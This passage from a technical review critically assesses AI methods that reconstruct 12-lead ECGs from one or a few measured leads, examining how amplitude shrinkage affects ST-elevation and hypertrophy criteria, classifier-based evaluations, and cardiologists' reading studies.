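This is why an R² of 0.05 implies a value of 0.95. The network is not quite the best possible predictor, but entering its SDs (477 and 132 µV) and R² into the general formula for a correlation gives 0.92, the published value. The steep slope therefore reflects the same defect as the low R², which is that the network could determine little about V3's R wave from lead I.

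If anything, the network shrinks its predictions slightly too little. Their SD is 132 µV, but at the same correlation, squared error would be lowest with an SD of √0.05 × 477, or 107 µV.

The choice of horizontal axis matters more for models that draw random plausible waves. Such a model could give its R waves the full SD of 477 µV. The slope would then disappear from the standard plot, even though the errors would be larger, while the squared correlation in Presacan and colleagues' version would still be about 0.48. For their own network, the standard plot would also slope, with a squared correlation of about 0.75. The absence of a slope in the standard plot shows that the real and reconstructed waves vary equally, but not that each reconstructed wave belongs to the right patient.

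The reduced spread of reconstructed amplitudes also explains another of their findings. R-wave amplitudes in leads I and V3 are almost unrelated in recorded ECGs (R² of 0.04) but much more closely related in the reconstructions (0.49). The slopes are similar, and reducing V3's SD from 477 to 132 µV without changing the slope would raise R² from 0.04 to about 0.52. Presacan and colleagues instead conclude that the network overuses its input.

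The predicted R waves are on average 15% too small in V3 and 35% too small in V2. This bias is a real defect, because the best predictor would get the average right. Part of the cause may be the L1 loss, which is minimised by predicting the median, and the median is below the mean when a few patients have very tall waves. The network may also be unable to determine exactly when the wave peaks, and averaging curves that peak at slightly different moments gives a lower, broader wave. Better training could correct the bias, but that would only reduce the typical error in V3's R wave from about 483 to 466 µV.

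### Intervals

Intervals were much more accurate than amplitudes. The table gives the errors when lead I was the only input. Each range covers nine in ten patients.

| Interval | Recorded mean ± SD | Range of errors | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (between beats) | 886 ± 161 ms | 0 to +2 ms | 0.97 |
| PR | 160 ± 23 ms | −22 to +20 ms | 0.66 |
| QRS duration | 91 ± 9 ms | −16 to +14 ms | 0.20 |
| QT | 397 ± 30 ms | −10 to +17 ms | 0.91 |

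The errors span about 30 ms for both QRS duration and QT, but R² is far lower for QRS duration. Healthy people's QRS durations are so similar that an error of this size hides most of the differences between them. QT varies more, so the same error lowers its R² less.

Presacan and colleagues suggest some clinical benchmarks in their criticism of an earlier adversarial network by Seo and colleagues. That network's 95% error ranges were about ±120 ms for RR, ±130 ms for QT and ±30 ms for QRS duration. With RR errors of up to 120 ms, a heart rate of 100 beats per minute could be measured as anything from 83 to 125, and a QRS complex that is 30 ms too long can lead to a false diagnosis of bundle branch block. The network by Presacan and colleagues has far smaller errors on all three measurements. Its PR errors are also no larger than the differences between two real devices, for which *Position-wise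 comparison of handheld 6-lead ECG versus the standard 12-lead ECG* reports limits of agreement of −15 to +39 ms in patients lying down.

This accuracy is weak evidence for reconstruction, because software can measure the intervals directly in lead I. The test also included no patients with bundle branch block, so it does not show whether the network would preserve an abnormally wide QRS complex.

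### What the ST errors do to a heart-attack threshold

For the ST segment, Presacan and colleagues report these 5th and 95th percentiles of the error:

| Lead | Predicted from I | Predicted from I and II |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | −230 to +98 µV | −171 to +142 µV |
| V3 | −195 to +100 µV | −161 to +122 µV |

An error of −230 µV would make a 4 mm ST elevation in V2 appear as 1.7 mm, below the 2 mm threshold for men aged 40 or over. One patient in twenty had an error at least that large.

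These ranges are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, though. For V3 and lead I, the published SDs and R² imply an error SD of about 48 µV. If the errors are normally distributed, nine in ten should lie between −80 and +78 µV, a range a little over half as wide as the one reported. For the R and T waves, the same calculation gives ranges close to the reported ones. The means and SDs describe the centre of the ST segment, and the percentiles may come from a different point on it.

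Even with the smaller errors, the reconstruction would miss many heart attacks. The means, SDs and R² give the average prediction for a true ST level y, in µV:

- V2: 70 + 0.31 × (y − 91)
- V3: 72 + 0.38 × (y − 73)

Suppose a 45-year-old man has 2.5 mm of ST elevation in V2 and V3. The predicted elevation would average 1.2 mm in V2 and 1.4 mm in V3, below his threshold of 2 mm and even below the 1.5 mm threshold for women. This calculation assumes that the relation found in normal ECGs continues to higher ST levels, which the study could not test. The STEMI criterion also uses the J point, not the centre of the ST segment.

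Shrinkage rarely creates ST elevation. If ST levels are normally distributed, about 5% of the recorded normal ECGs have more than 2 mm of ST elevation in V2, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the reconstructions from lead I. Reconstruction overestimates the ST level mostly in patients whose ST segment is low. An ST depression of 1 mm in V2, a possible sign of damage to the back of the heart, would on average appear level.

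### Is the verdict too broad?

Presacan and colleagues apply their conclusion to AI-based 12-lead reconstruction in general. They would rather use AI to get more out of the leads a device records.

The review *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG*, published the same day (25 April 2025), is much more favourable. It describes linear and nonlinear methods as promising, with correlations above 0.90. The two papers differ mainly in their criteria for success, since a high correlation does not show that wave heights are right. *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technologies for the Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndromes* goes further and calls the approach technically mature, citing errors below 13 µV reported by Grande-Fidalgo and colleagues. But those errors came from patient-specific models tested within minutes of being fitted.

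The first of three reasonable objections to Presacan and colleagues' study is that all the ECGs were normal. Large abnormalities often affect several leads at once, so R² might be higher in a mixed group of patients. But shrinkage does the most harm to patients with extreme values, and the study left most of them out.

The lack of a chest lead in the input is a more serious limitation, because the limb leads barely record the front-to-back component that dominates V2 and V3. We can therefore infer little from the results about devices that measure V1, V3 or V5. Adding V3 clearly improved Mason and colleagues' reconstructions, although they scored whole traces rather than wave heights.

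The dataset was also modest. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that their network is not optimal and that more data might help. Nobody knows how much, but the R² of 0.05 for the R wave in V3 would have to rise a lot before that measurement was of any use for diagnosis.

*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I with Metadata Integration* recommends reconstructed leads for triage, remote monitoring, alerts and tracking a patient over time, but not for full diagnosis. This is sensible for rhythm alerts, which depend on timing, but less convincing for chest pain, where triage depends on the ST segment. Tracking has a similar problem. If reconstruction shrinks changes within one patient as much as it shrinks differences between patients, a new 1 mm ST rise in V3 would appear as 0.4 mm.

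### Newer studies with diseased patients or chest leads

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From one to twelve*, answer the objection about normal ECGs by training and testing their network on PTB-XL recordings with all diagnoses. The network, TONet, predicts the other 11 leads from lead I. In 2,158 test recordings, the bias was below 0.003 mV in every lead, and the limits of agreement were about ±0.15 mV in aVR and aVL, ±0.33 mV in V1 and ±0.51 mV in V3. When they retrained the network on the Chinese Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, the limits widened to ±0.57 mV in V3 and ±0.63 mV in V6.

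Each point in Hu and colleagues' plots is a single sample of the trace, not a measured wave. Most samples lie near the baseline, and positive and negative voltages largely cancel over ten seconds, so the bias would be close to zero even if the reconstruction showed every wave at half its true height. The tiny bias therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the network neither overestimates nor underestimates voltages. Because most samples lie near the baseline, the limits probably also understate the errors at the peaks.

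Their method of scaling voltages may also make the results look better than they would be in practice. They rescaled each recording by its own mean and SD, then used the same two numbers to convert the predictions back to millivolts. If these numbers were calculated from all 12 leads, the conversion would be impossible on a watch that records only lead I.

Hu and colleagues rule out using the reconstructions to detect STEMI because the limits exceed the 0.1 mV threshold that applies in most leads. They are more hopeful about hypertrophy because the limits are much smaller than the 3.5 mV required by the Sokolow-Lyon rule. That comparison is misleading, because the limits should be compared with the patient's distance from the threshold. In Presacan and colleagues' normal ECGs, the S wave in V1 and the R wave in V6 add up to 1.9 mV on average, which is only 1.6 mV below the threshold.

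Shrinkage makes this worse. A patient with 1.9 mV in each of the two waves has a total of 3.8 mV, which meets the rule. If the relations in Presacan and colleagues' data hold at these heights, the average reconstruction from lead I would show 1.0 mV in V1 and 1.25 mV in V6, a total of about 2.2 mV, which looks normal.

Studies that do include a chest lead have mostly not measured wave heights:

- Lomoio and colleagues used up to two chest leads and many abnormal ECGs, but they rescaled every lead and did not assess voltages.
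- Guan and colleagues give the errors of WearECG for each lead, but not for wave heights or intervals.
- Chmelevsky and Khamzin, in *Reconstruction of 12-Lead ECG From 3-Lead Wearable Monitoring*, trained a network with inputs I, II and V2 on 41,170 recordings that included conduction blocks and heart attacks. Their stated measures are correlation, absolute error and squared error.
- The review of 39 works describes a linear method based on leads I and V2 that did worse in patients with bundle branch block or a heart attack than in healthy people. This result, too, is for whole traces.

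Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LVCG*, tested a model with three or five input leads on PTB, a dataset with many heart-attack patients. They measured squared and absolute errors over whole traces, so the scores do not show which waves were wrong. The model treats the heart as a single dipole and uses the same lead directions for every patient, which may contribute to the errors.

Fang and colleagues measured R-peak timing, QRS duration and QT in abnormal ECGs, and found smaller errors with their model than with rival models. But their model fills gaps in partly recorded leads. Its input includes some of the patient's own V3, which makes the task much easier than predicting V3 from other leads alone.

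In *Parameter-Efficient 12-Lead ECG Reconstruction from a Single Lead*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported only squared and absolute errors. When a reviewer asked about the timing and height of the peaks, they replied that they had measured QRS timing but left it out for lack of space. They said the timing errors were about 20% and 30% lower than those of two rival models, but didn't give the errors in milliseconds. Another reviewer asked how well the method preserved the signs of bundle branch block and heart attack.

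### Invented and erased findings in single patients

To show that reconstruction has erased or invented a finding, a study has to present the recorded and reconstructed leads from the same patient and measure the diagnostic feature in both. Published examples seldom do this. Presacan and colleagues' examples all come from normal ECGs, so they cannot show whether reconstruction erases signs of disease.

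The closest example of an erased finding is in *ECG-WM* (2026), which presents a model for simulating how a drug changes a patient's ECG. In one patient with several heart abnormalities and one missing lead, a rival model called DADM produced overly smooth waves with weaker abnormal features, which is how shrinkage would look. However, the comparison is a figure without measurements, published by the developers of the model DADM was compared with.

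The poor examples from Lomoio and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence because they were chosen by a fixed rule. But every lead was rescaled, so the example with left ventricular hypertrophy cannot show whether the S wave in V3 fell below the voltage needed for the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues chose an example with a correlation near the top of the range, at 0.911, compared with 0.673 for the whole test set. It preserved the notches in the QRS complexes of V2 and V3.

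Researchers warn about invented findings more often than they document them. Zhang and colleagues left generative models out of their benchmark because such models may add diagnostic features that the patient does not have. Their regression models do not sample randomly, but they also use patterns from other patients to fill in what the measured leads do not determine.

Hu and colleagues warn that adversarial networks may fabricate ST elevation or Q waves. They argue that TONet avoids this because it also learns to classify diagnoses, so training penalises false waves. However, the classifier receives the network's internal features rather than the finished trace, so a false wave added in the final layers would not affect it. Training with the classifier raised the overall correlation only from 0.663 to 0.673.

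Doctors' readings provide some evidence, for groups of patients, of whether reconstruction erases or invents findings. In Mason and colleagues' test, cardiologists missed more heart attacks in the reconstructions than in the recorded ECGs but raised no false alarms, which suggests that reconstruction erased findings. Physicians reading WearECG's reconstructions saw a heart attack in 16 of 29 ECGs from patients without one. Reconstruction may have invented those findings, or the same physicians might have misread the recorded ECGs too.

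## Tests with automatic classifiers

Most researchers who test diagnosis on reconstructions use a classifier, a program that gives each ECG a score for each diagnosis, because it can read thousands of ECGs in the time a cardiologist needs for a few. The results look much better than one would expect from the shrunken wave heights. On reconstructions that include one measured chest lead, some classifiers do almost as well as on recorded ECGs. How much this matters for a patient depends on how the researchers trained the classifier and which diagnoses they counted.

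### Frozen and retrained classifiers

A frozen classifier is trained on recorded ECGs and then applied to reconstructions without any adjustment. Its score shows how well existing 12-lead software would work on reconstructed ECGs. If the score is lower than on recorded ECGs, either the reconstruction has lost the finding or it looks different from the ECGs used in training, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

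A retrained classifier learns from reconstructions labelled with the patients' diagnoses. Its score shows how much diagnostic information the reconstructions carry, in whatever form. If R waves of 1.8 mV usually appear as 1.2 mV in the reconstructions, the classifier can learn to treat 1.2 mV as tall, but a doctor who applies the published criteria will call it normal. Good results from a retrained classifier are therefore weaker evidence that doctors could use the reconstructions.

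In both designs, the AUROC can hide shrinkage because it depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. In the earlier example with an R² of 0.25, the conditional mean almost never exceeds 1.8 mV, so a reader using that threshold would miss nearly all of the 228 tall waves. Ranking the same patients by predicted height still gives an AUROC of about 0.82.

### BiMa-ECGSR: a frozen classifier

Lomoio and colleagues trained a classifier on about 17,400 recorded ECGs from PTB-XL and applied it unchanged to reconstructions of 2,158 others. The classifier sorts ECGs into five overlapping groups: normal, heart attack (old or new), ST and T wave changes, conduction faults and hypertrophy. The table gives the average AUROC over the five groups. It was 0.912 on the recorded ECGs.

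| Measured leads | Reconstructed by the network | Reconstructed by the linear filter |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| II | 0.843 | 0.787 |
| I, II | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| I, II, V1 | 0.903 | 0.897 |
| I, II, V2 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| I, II, V1, V4 | 0.908 | 0.902 |

Detection of heart attacks depended most on having a chest lead. The AUROC was 0.924 on recorded ECGs, 0.914 on ECGs reconstructed from leads I, II and V1, 0.823 on those from lead II alone and 0.770 on those from lead I alone. For hypertrophy, it was 0.842 on recorded ECGs, 0.830 on ECGs reconstructed from four leads and 0.764 on those from lead II alone.

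When the device measures a chest lead, the choice of reconstruction method hardly affects this classifier's performance. The network's advantage over the linear filter was 0.056 with lead II and 0.006 with leads I, II and V1.

However, the test cannot detect shrinkage, because the classifier also receives rescaled leads. Halving the height of every wave would leave its score unchanged. The classifier can still use proportions within a lead, such as the ST level relative to the R wave. This may be enough to detect many heart attacks, but not to apply hypertrophy criteria based on absolute voltage.

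They also tested the frozen classifier on the American and Chinese recordings. On ECGs reconstructed from leads I, II and V1, it scored 0.871 in Georgia and 0.924 in China, against 0.871 and 0.926 on the recorded ECGs. They suggest that hospitals could run 12-lead software on five-electrode telemetry with little loss "for the labels studied here". That qualification matters because the external test used a different list of 12 labels, which covered rhythm disorders, conduction faults and hypertrophy but not heart attacks. Reconstruction also affects these labels less. On PTB-XL, reconstruction from lead II lowered the score by 0.024 for the 12 labels and by 0.069 for the five groups.

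### Acute heart attacks in the Scripps data

Mason and colleagues built a separate network to detect acute heart attacks from leads I, II and V1 to V6. Its AUROC was 0.95 on both recorded ECGs and reconstructions from leads I, II and V3, and 0.92 on reconstructions from leads I and II. Among ECGs with signs of ischaemia, where a second heart attack pattern is harder to detect, the AUROC was 0.90 on both recorded ECGs and three-lead reconstructions, and 0.85 on two-lead reconstructions.

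The drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.92 could substantially increase false alarms. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in patients with and without heart attacks, catching 90% of the heart attacks means false alarms in about 15% of the other patients at an AUROC of 0.95, and in about 24% at 0.92.

The good result without a chest lead is probably due in part to where the heart attacks were. About half of those with a stated location affected the lower or back wall. Damage to the lower wall appears in leads II, III and aVF, which the system measures or calculates exactly. Heart attacks at the front of the heart are a harder test, but they have little weight in the overall AUROC.

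The labels came from the original ECG reports, which a clinician had checked, so the AUROC measures agreement with an earlier reading of the same ECG. It does not show how many patients had a blocked artery. Mason and colleagues do not say in their main text whether the classifier was trained on recorded ECGs, reconstructions or both. If they trained a separate version for each input, the equal scores of 0.95 show that the reconstructions kept the information the classifier needed, but not that existing software could interpret them.

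### WearECG by diagnosis

Guan and colleagues built their classifier from ECGFounder, a network pretrained on more than 10 million ECGs. They froze it and trained a new final layer on WearECG's reconstructions from leads II, V1 and V5. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average AUROC over 36 labels was 0.833 for reconstructions and 0.847 for recorded ECGs, but there were large differences between diagnoses.

| Diagnosis (MIMIC-IV-ECG) | Recorded ECG | Reconstruction | II, V1 and V5 only |
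|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.959 | 0.941 | 0.937 |
| Delay between atria and ventricles | 0.928 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| Acute heart attack or STEMI | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.679 |
| Enlarged left atrium | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.639 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.767 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.927 |

Many of the 36 labels are rhythms, which can be identified from little more than one lead, so reconstruction affects them little. They lower the average loss to 0.013, but the loss was 0.031 for acute heart attacks and about 0.08 for hypertrophy and an enlarged left atrium.

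The hypertrophy result is also weak evidence about wave heights, because this classifier, too, receives leads rescaled to a common standard deviation. One of the labels is "voltage criteria for hypertrophy", which a program could check by adding up wave heights, yet the classifier's AUROC for that label was only 0.616 on recorded ECGs.

WearECG learned from MIMIC-IV-ECG, so PTB-XL is the more demanding test. The results for the location of a heart attack were clearly worse there:

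| Location (PTB-XL) | Recorded ECG | Reconstruction | II, V1 and V5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior (front wall) | 0.647 | 0.583 | 0.629 |
| Anterolateral | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.747 |
| Anteroseptal | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.840 |
| Inferior (lower wall) | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.737 |
| Lateral (side wall) | 0.913 | 0.846 | 0.559 |
| Septal (between the ventricles) | 0.946 | 0.745 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.876 | 0.789 | 0.698 |

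On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average over the same six locations was 0.876 for reconstructions and 0.882 for recorded ECGs. The loss grew from 0.005 there to 0.087 on PTB-XL, which has different patients from a different hospital. It was largest for septal heart attacks, at 0.013 on MIMIC-IV-ECG and 0.202 on PTB-XL. WearECG measures one of the two leads closest to the septum, V1 and V2, and has to predict the other.

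### Repeated figures in the PTB-XL table

Guan and colleagues also compare reconstructed and recorded ECGs for 24 diagnoses on PTB-XL, but that comparison can't be relied on. For 19 of the 24 diagnoses, the AUROC for recorded ECGs is identical to the MIMIC-IV-ECG value to four decimal places. For example, both datasets have 0.8468 for a normal ECG and 0.8734 for an acute heart attack. Datasets of different patients from different countries would practically never agree this closely.

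The other five values also give reason for doubt. The values for right atrial enlargement, right ventricular hypertrophy and supraventricular tachycardia are each exactly 0.1000 higher than on MIMIC-IV-ECG. The value for left bundle branch block is exactly 0.2400 higher, and the value for atrial fibrillation differs by 0.0003. The location table does not have this problem.

The figures first appeared in Guan and colleagues' October 2025 preprint. *PLOS Digital Health* published a later version in May 2026 with the same classifier tables, including the repeated values. That version resolves an earlier discrepancy by giving the Fréchet distance for leads II, V1 and V5 as 12.64 in both the text and the table, which is slightly worse than for lead I alone.

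The PTB-XL columns for reconstructions and for the three measured leads do not repeat the MIMIC-IV-ECG values. On PTB-XL, the reconstructions averaged 0.847 and the three measured leads averaged 0.833, so reconstruction gained 0.014, compared with 0.050 on MIMIC-IV-ECG. For acute heart attacks, the reconstructions scored 0.647 on PTB-XL, far below the 0.843 on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

### All 4,094 lead sets

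In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark that covers every choice of 1 to 11 leads. They fitted two versions of linear regression and a small convolutional network to all 4,094 lead sets, and a transformer (a network built from attention layers) to 32 of them. A frozen classifier then sorted the reconstructions into the same five groups that Lomoio and colleagues used.

They scored the classifier with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

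F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier. Its average over the five groups was 0.675 on recorded ECGs. On reconstructed ECGs, the mean over all lead sets of the same size rose from 0.408 with one lead to 0.631 with four, 0.659 with six and 0.675 with eleven.

The table shows the best results for each number of leads, with the correlation first and F1 second.

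| Measured leads | Linear regression | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 / 0.526 | 0.765 / 0.533 | 0.783 / 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.822 / 0.652 | 0.900 / 0.654 | 0.901 / 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.912 / 0.680 | 0.950 / 0.677 | 0.948 / 0.676 |

With one lead, the convolutional network raised the correlation by 0.232 over linear regression, but F1 by only 0.007. Linear regression from a single lead multiplies that lead by a constant for each missing lead, so all 12 leads are scaled copies of one trace, some of them upside down. The network's leads look far more like a real ECG, yet the classifier performed almost no better on them, as one would expect if the measured lead limits the diagnosis.

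With one lead, Lomoio and colleagues' network did improve on their linear filter, by 0.038 to 0.056 in AUROC. Their network has about 50 times as many parameters as the convolutional network here, and AUROC, unlike F1, does not depend on a fixed decision threshold. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

Some of the best scores are slightly too high because Zhang and colleagues picked the best lead set of each size using the same 2,198 recordings on which they report its score. There are 924 ways to choose six leads, and the highest of 924 noisy scores will be partly due to luck. This may be why ECGs reconstructed by linear regression from six leads (0.680) appear to score higher than the recorded ECGs. When they repeated the search on the Chinese Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, at most one of the three best sets of each size from two leads upwards was also among the three best on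 PTB-XL. They attribute this to the different mix of diseases, which is plausible, but chance would have the same effect.

It is also hard to say which set of leads is best for diagnosis. In the Chinese recordings, leads II, V1, V2 and V5 gave a higher F1 than III, aVR, V2 and V4 (0.706 against 0.691). On PTB-XL, the second set scored higher (0.671 against 0.667).

For heart attacks, the best single lead overall (II) gave an F1 of 0.313, and the best pair (aVR and aVF) gave 0.533. aVR and aVF are limb leads that together determine all six limb leads, so the improvement came from completing that set. Zhang and colleagues instead credit it to a chest lead and recommend using at least one for heart-attack triage. Adding V2, a chest lead, to a pair of limb leads raised F1 further, to 0.599, which better supports their recommendation.

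### What the electrode count does to the ranking

To recommend lead sets for devices, Zhang and colleagues balance F1 against the number of electrodes, E. They count four electrodes if the set includes any limb lead, plus one for each chest lead. V6 alone therefore counts as one, but it takes five with the limb electrodes that form its reference. Their score, with equal weight on accuracy and convenience, is:

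score = ½ · F1/0.6751 + ½ · (1 − (E − 1)/9)

The table recalculates it for their three recommended sets.

| Lead set | F1 | Electrodes counted | Published formula | Electrodes needed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V6 | 0.509 | 1 | 0.877 | 5 | 0.655 |
| I, II, aVR, aVF | 0.616 | 4 | 0.790 | 4 | 0.790 |
| Six limb leads and V1 | 0.657 | 5 | 0.764 | 5 | 0.764 |

V6 falls from first place to last. The six limb leads plus V1 also need five electrodes and have a much higher F1, so no weighting of accuracy and convenience could favour V6.

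### Checks on the frozen classifier

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether freezing the classifier had put reconstructions at a disadvantage. When they retrained its final layer on reconstructions, F1 changed by +0.0006 for I, II, aVR and aVF, and by −0.0033 for the six limb leads and V1. Using a classifier that had not been trained on reconstructions therefore does not seem to have lowered F1 much for these two lead sets, although retraining the whole classifier might have made more difference.

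A frozen classifier can also overstate the quality of reconstructions. On the Chinese recordings, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.756 for linear reconstructions from V6 and 0.706 for recorded 12-lead ECGs, counting only three of the five groups. They attribute this to the reconstructions resembling the German ECGs on which both the reconstruction model and the classifier were trained. Such a resemblance could raise the F1 without adding information about the patient. But the 0.756 is doubtful, because they also report that aVR is the best single lead for linear regression on these recordings, with an F1 of only 0.649.

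The main result from other hospitals, that the recommended sets keep at least 83% of their F1, also covers only normal ECGs, ST and T wave changes, and conduction faults. For heart attacks and hypertrophy, F1 was about 0.28 to 0.33 on the Chinese recordings, compared with 0.50 to 0.70 on PTB-XL.

Much of that drop may be unrelated to reconstruction. Only 4.3% of the Chinese recordings had a heart-attack label, compared with 25.1% in PTB-XL, and F1 falls when a disease is rarer. A classifier that detects 70% of heart attacks and raises false alarms in 10% of other patients would have an F1 of 0.70 at the PTB-XL rate and 0.36 at the Chinese rate. The labels also differ between the two collections.

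### Does reconstruction beat classifying the measured leads directly?

A reconstruction contains no diagnostic information that the measured leads lack, so a classifier trained well enough on those leads should do at least as well as one given the reconstruction. In WearECG's results for acute heart attacks, classification scored 0.679 from the three measured leads and 0.843 from the reconstruction calculated from them. This difference must come from the classifier or its training.

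The most likely explanation is that ECGFounder was built for 12 leads. Guan and colleagues do not say what input replaced the nine missing leads. If it was flat lines, the network's frozen layers had to process input they had not been trained on, and the new final layer could only reweight the resulting features. Reconstruction gives the same network input in the 12-lead format it was trained on.

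Chacun and colleagues tested how missing leads affect a 12-lead arrhythmia classifier. They removed V2, V4 and V5 and scored the classifier using the rule from a public competition. It scored 0.476 with the real leads and 0.307 with zeros in their place. Reconstructing the leads with a diffusion model raised the score to 0.424, recovering about 70% of the loss, and reconstructing them with an adversarial network raised it to 0.397.

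Fang and colleagues found an even larger effect with ECGs that showed only 2.5 seconds of each lead. The AUROC was 0.704 with the gaps left in and 0.923 after their model filled them, close to the result on complete ECGs. Filling gaps in time is easier than predicting a whole lead, but the AUROC of 0.704 again shows how poorly the classifier handled incomplete input.

WearECG's own results also suggest that the final layer was trained on fuller recordings and then tested on ones with most leads missing. With one lead, the AUROC for left axis deviation was 0.283, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A final layer trained on single-lead inputs would be unlikely to rank patients so consistently in the wrong order.

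Classification from the three measured leads also had a higher AUROC than classification from the recorded 12-lead ECG for left axis deviation (0.927 against 0.856) and for a block in one branch of the left conduction system (0.960 against 0.903). Since the 12 leads include those three, the difference again must come from the classifier or its training. If training alone can shift the AUROC by 0.07, the loss of 0.031 for acute heart attacks is also less certain than it looks.

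### Separately trained classifiers

A fair comparison needs a separate classifier trained on each kind of input. In *Does a Reduced ECG Lead Set Contain the Full 12-lead ECG Information*, Xue, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) trained three networks with the same structure on two million ECGs from the Mayo Clinic and tested them on 500,000 others. One network received the full ECG, another only leads I, II, V2 and V4, and the third those four leads plus synthesized versions of the missing chest leads.

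The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve because the AUROCs were so high that they barely differed. This area is roughly the share of positive results that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Unlike AUROC, it falls when a disease is rare.

| Diagnosis | Full ECG | I, II, V2, V4 | Same four plus synthesized leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
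| Left bundle branch block | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Old heart attack | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Acute heart attack | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Classifiers using four measured leads performed as well as those using the full ECG on every diagnosis tested except hypertrophy. Adding the synthesized leads did not change performance, so it did not make up the loss for hypertrophy. That loss is barely visible in the AUROC, which was 0.98 with the full ECG and 0.97 with four leads. For acute heart attacks, even the full ECG produced many false alarms, with a precision-recall area of only 0.45 despite an AUROC of 0.99.

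The experiment is a weak test of AI reconstruction, though. Xue and colleagues synthesized the leads with linear regression, so each was a weighted sum of the four measured leads, which the classifier could have calculated itself. The networks also received one averaged heartbeat per lead, which removes rhythm information. Eight of the nine researchers work at AliveCor, which sells ECG recorders with few leads and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that few leads suffice.

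A neural network might help more where labelled ECGs are scarce. It can learn how leads relate to one another from recordings without diagnoses, which could improve a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled ECGs. The classifier trained on two million labelled ECGs probably had little left to gain.

Newer studies of direct classification suggest the same, although they do not include reconstructions for comparison. *ECG for laboratory values* (2026) describes networks that sort patients into three levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. The AUROC was 0.738 with one lead and 0.752 with 12. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) also reports that using 12 leads improves detection of structural heart disease consistently but only modestly.

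Neither result extends to findings that appear in just a few leads. *Tracing the Heart's Pathways* (2025) tested a pretrained network on PTB-XL with various leads missing. The network performed worse without V1 to V6, and extra leads helped most with diagnoses that depend on waveform shape. A device that lacks those leads has the same problem whether it classifies its own recording or reconstructs the other leads first. Reconstruction is mainly useful for running 12-lead software that the user cannot retrain.

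## Readings by cardiologists

Cardiologists can judge whether a reconstructed ECG looks real, or they can use it to diagnose the patient. A realistic ECG can still lead to the wrong diagnosis, although some studies present realism as a sign that diagnoses made from it are reliable.

### Telling real ECGs from reconstructed ones

Guan and colleagues gave three cardiologists a shuffled set of 50 ECGs, some recorded and some reconstructed by WearECG, and asked them to label each as real or generated. The cardiologists found the task hard, labelling 52%, 44% and 44% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the highest score is wide, from about 39% to 65%.

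These readings did not test diagnostic accuracy, because nobody compared a reconstruction with the same patient's recorded ECG. If a program ignored the measured leads and printed a healthy stranger's real ECG for every patient, cardiologists could only guess which printouts were genuine, and they would miss every heart attack. Presacan and colleagues' reconstructions had a milder form of this problem, because they looked realistic but their R waves in V3 varied little between patients.

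Readers can also reject an ECG whose voltages are real. *GenECG* describes images that plot every lead exactly from real patients' recordings in PTB-XL. In a first round of tests, health professionals told these images from real-world ECGs with 63.9% accuracy. The researchers then used the readers' comments to make the images look more authentic, still using real recordings, and accuracy fell to 53.3%.

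In *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* (2023), one cardiologist reviewed real ECGs and synthetic ones that a diffusion model had generated from diagnosis labels. The cardiologist judged 17 of 22 synthetic ECGs to be real, and 17 of 22 real ones. The cardiologist confirmed the labelled diagnosis in 68% of the synthetic ECGs but only 45% of the real ones. With 22 ECGs in each group, that difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the model generates typical examples of each diagnosis, while real patients' ECGs are often less clear. In reconstruction, it would be an error to produce an ECG that looks more typical of a disease than the patient's own.

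Other projects also assess realism and clinical content separately. Cardiologists assessed the simulated ECGs in *MedalCare-XL* in two tests, one on whether the signals were real and one on which disease they showed. For *DiffuSETS*, which generates ECGs from written reports, experts separately checked whether 100 generated ECGs matched their reports.

The one good use of realism tests in a diagnostic study is to check the blinding. If cardiologists can spot the reconstructions, they may read them more cautiously than the recorded ECGs, which would distort the comparison.

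*PPGFlowECG* (2025) tested both whether cardiologists could tell synthesized ECGs from real ones and whether the synthesized ECGs helped them make a diagnosis. Its model generates an ECG from a photoplethysmogram (PPG), the optical pulse signal that a smartwatch records, without using any ECG lead. Five cardiologists tried to separate 50 real from 50 synthesized ECGs, and most scored close to chance, although one reached 65%. The same five then looked for atrial fibrillation in 100 segments, half of which had it. They were right 81% of the time with the PPG alone, 87% with the PPG and a synthesized ECG, and 89% with the PPG and the real ECG.

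Having all three conditions makes the result easy to interpret. The gain from 81% to 87% probably came from the familiar format, since the synthesized ECG adds no information about the patient. Readers had higher sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they recognise) with the synthesized ECG than with the real one, at 92% versus 88%, but lower specificity (the share of cases without the disease they correctly clear), at 88% versus 93%. However, atrial fibrillation is a favourable test case because its irregular timing is already visible in the pulse.

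### Heart attacks in WearECG's reconstructions

Guan and colleagues also asked physicians to look for heart attacks in 55 of WearECG's reconstructions. The physicians did not see the recorded ECGs or any algorithm's prediction.

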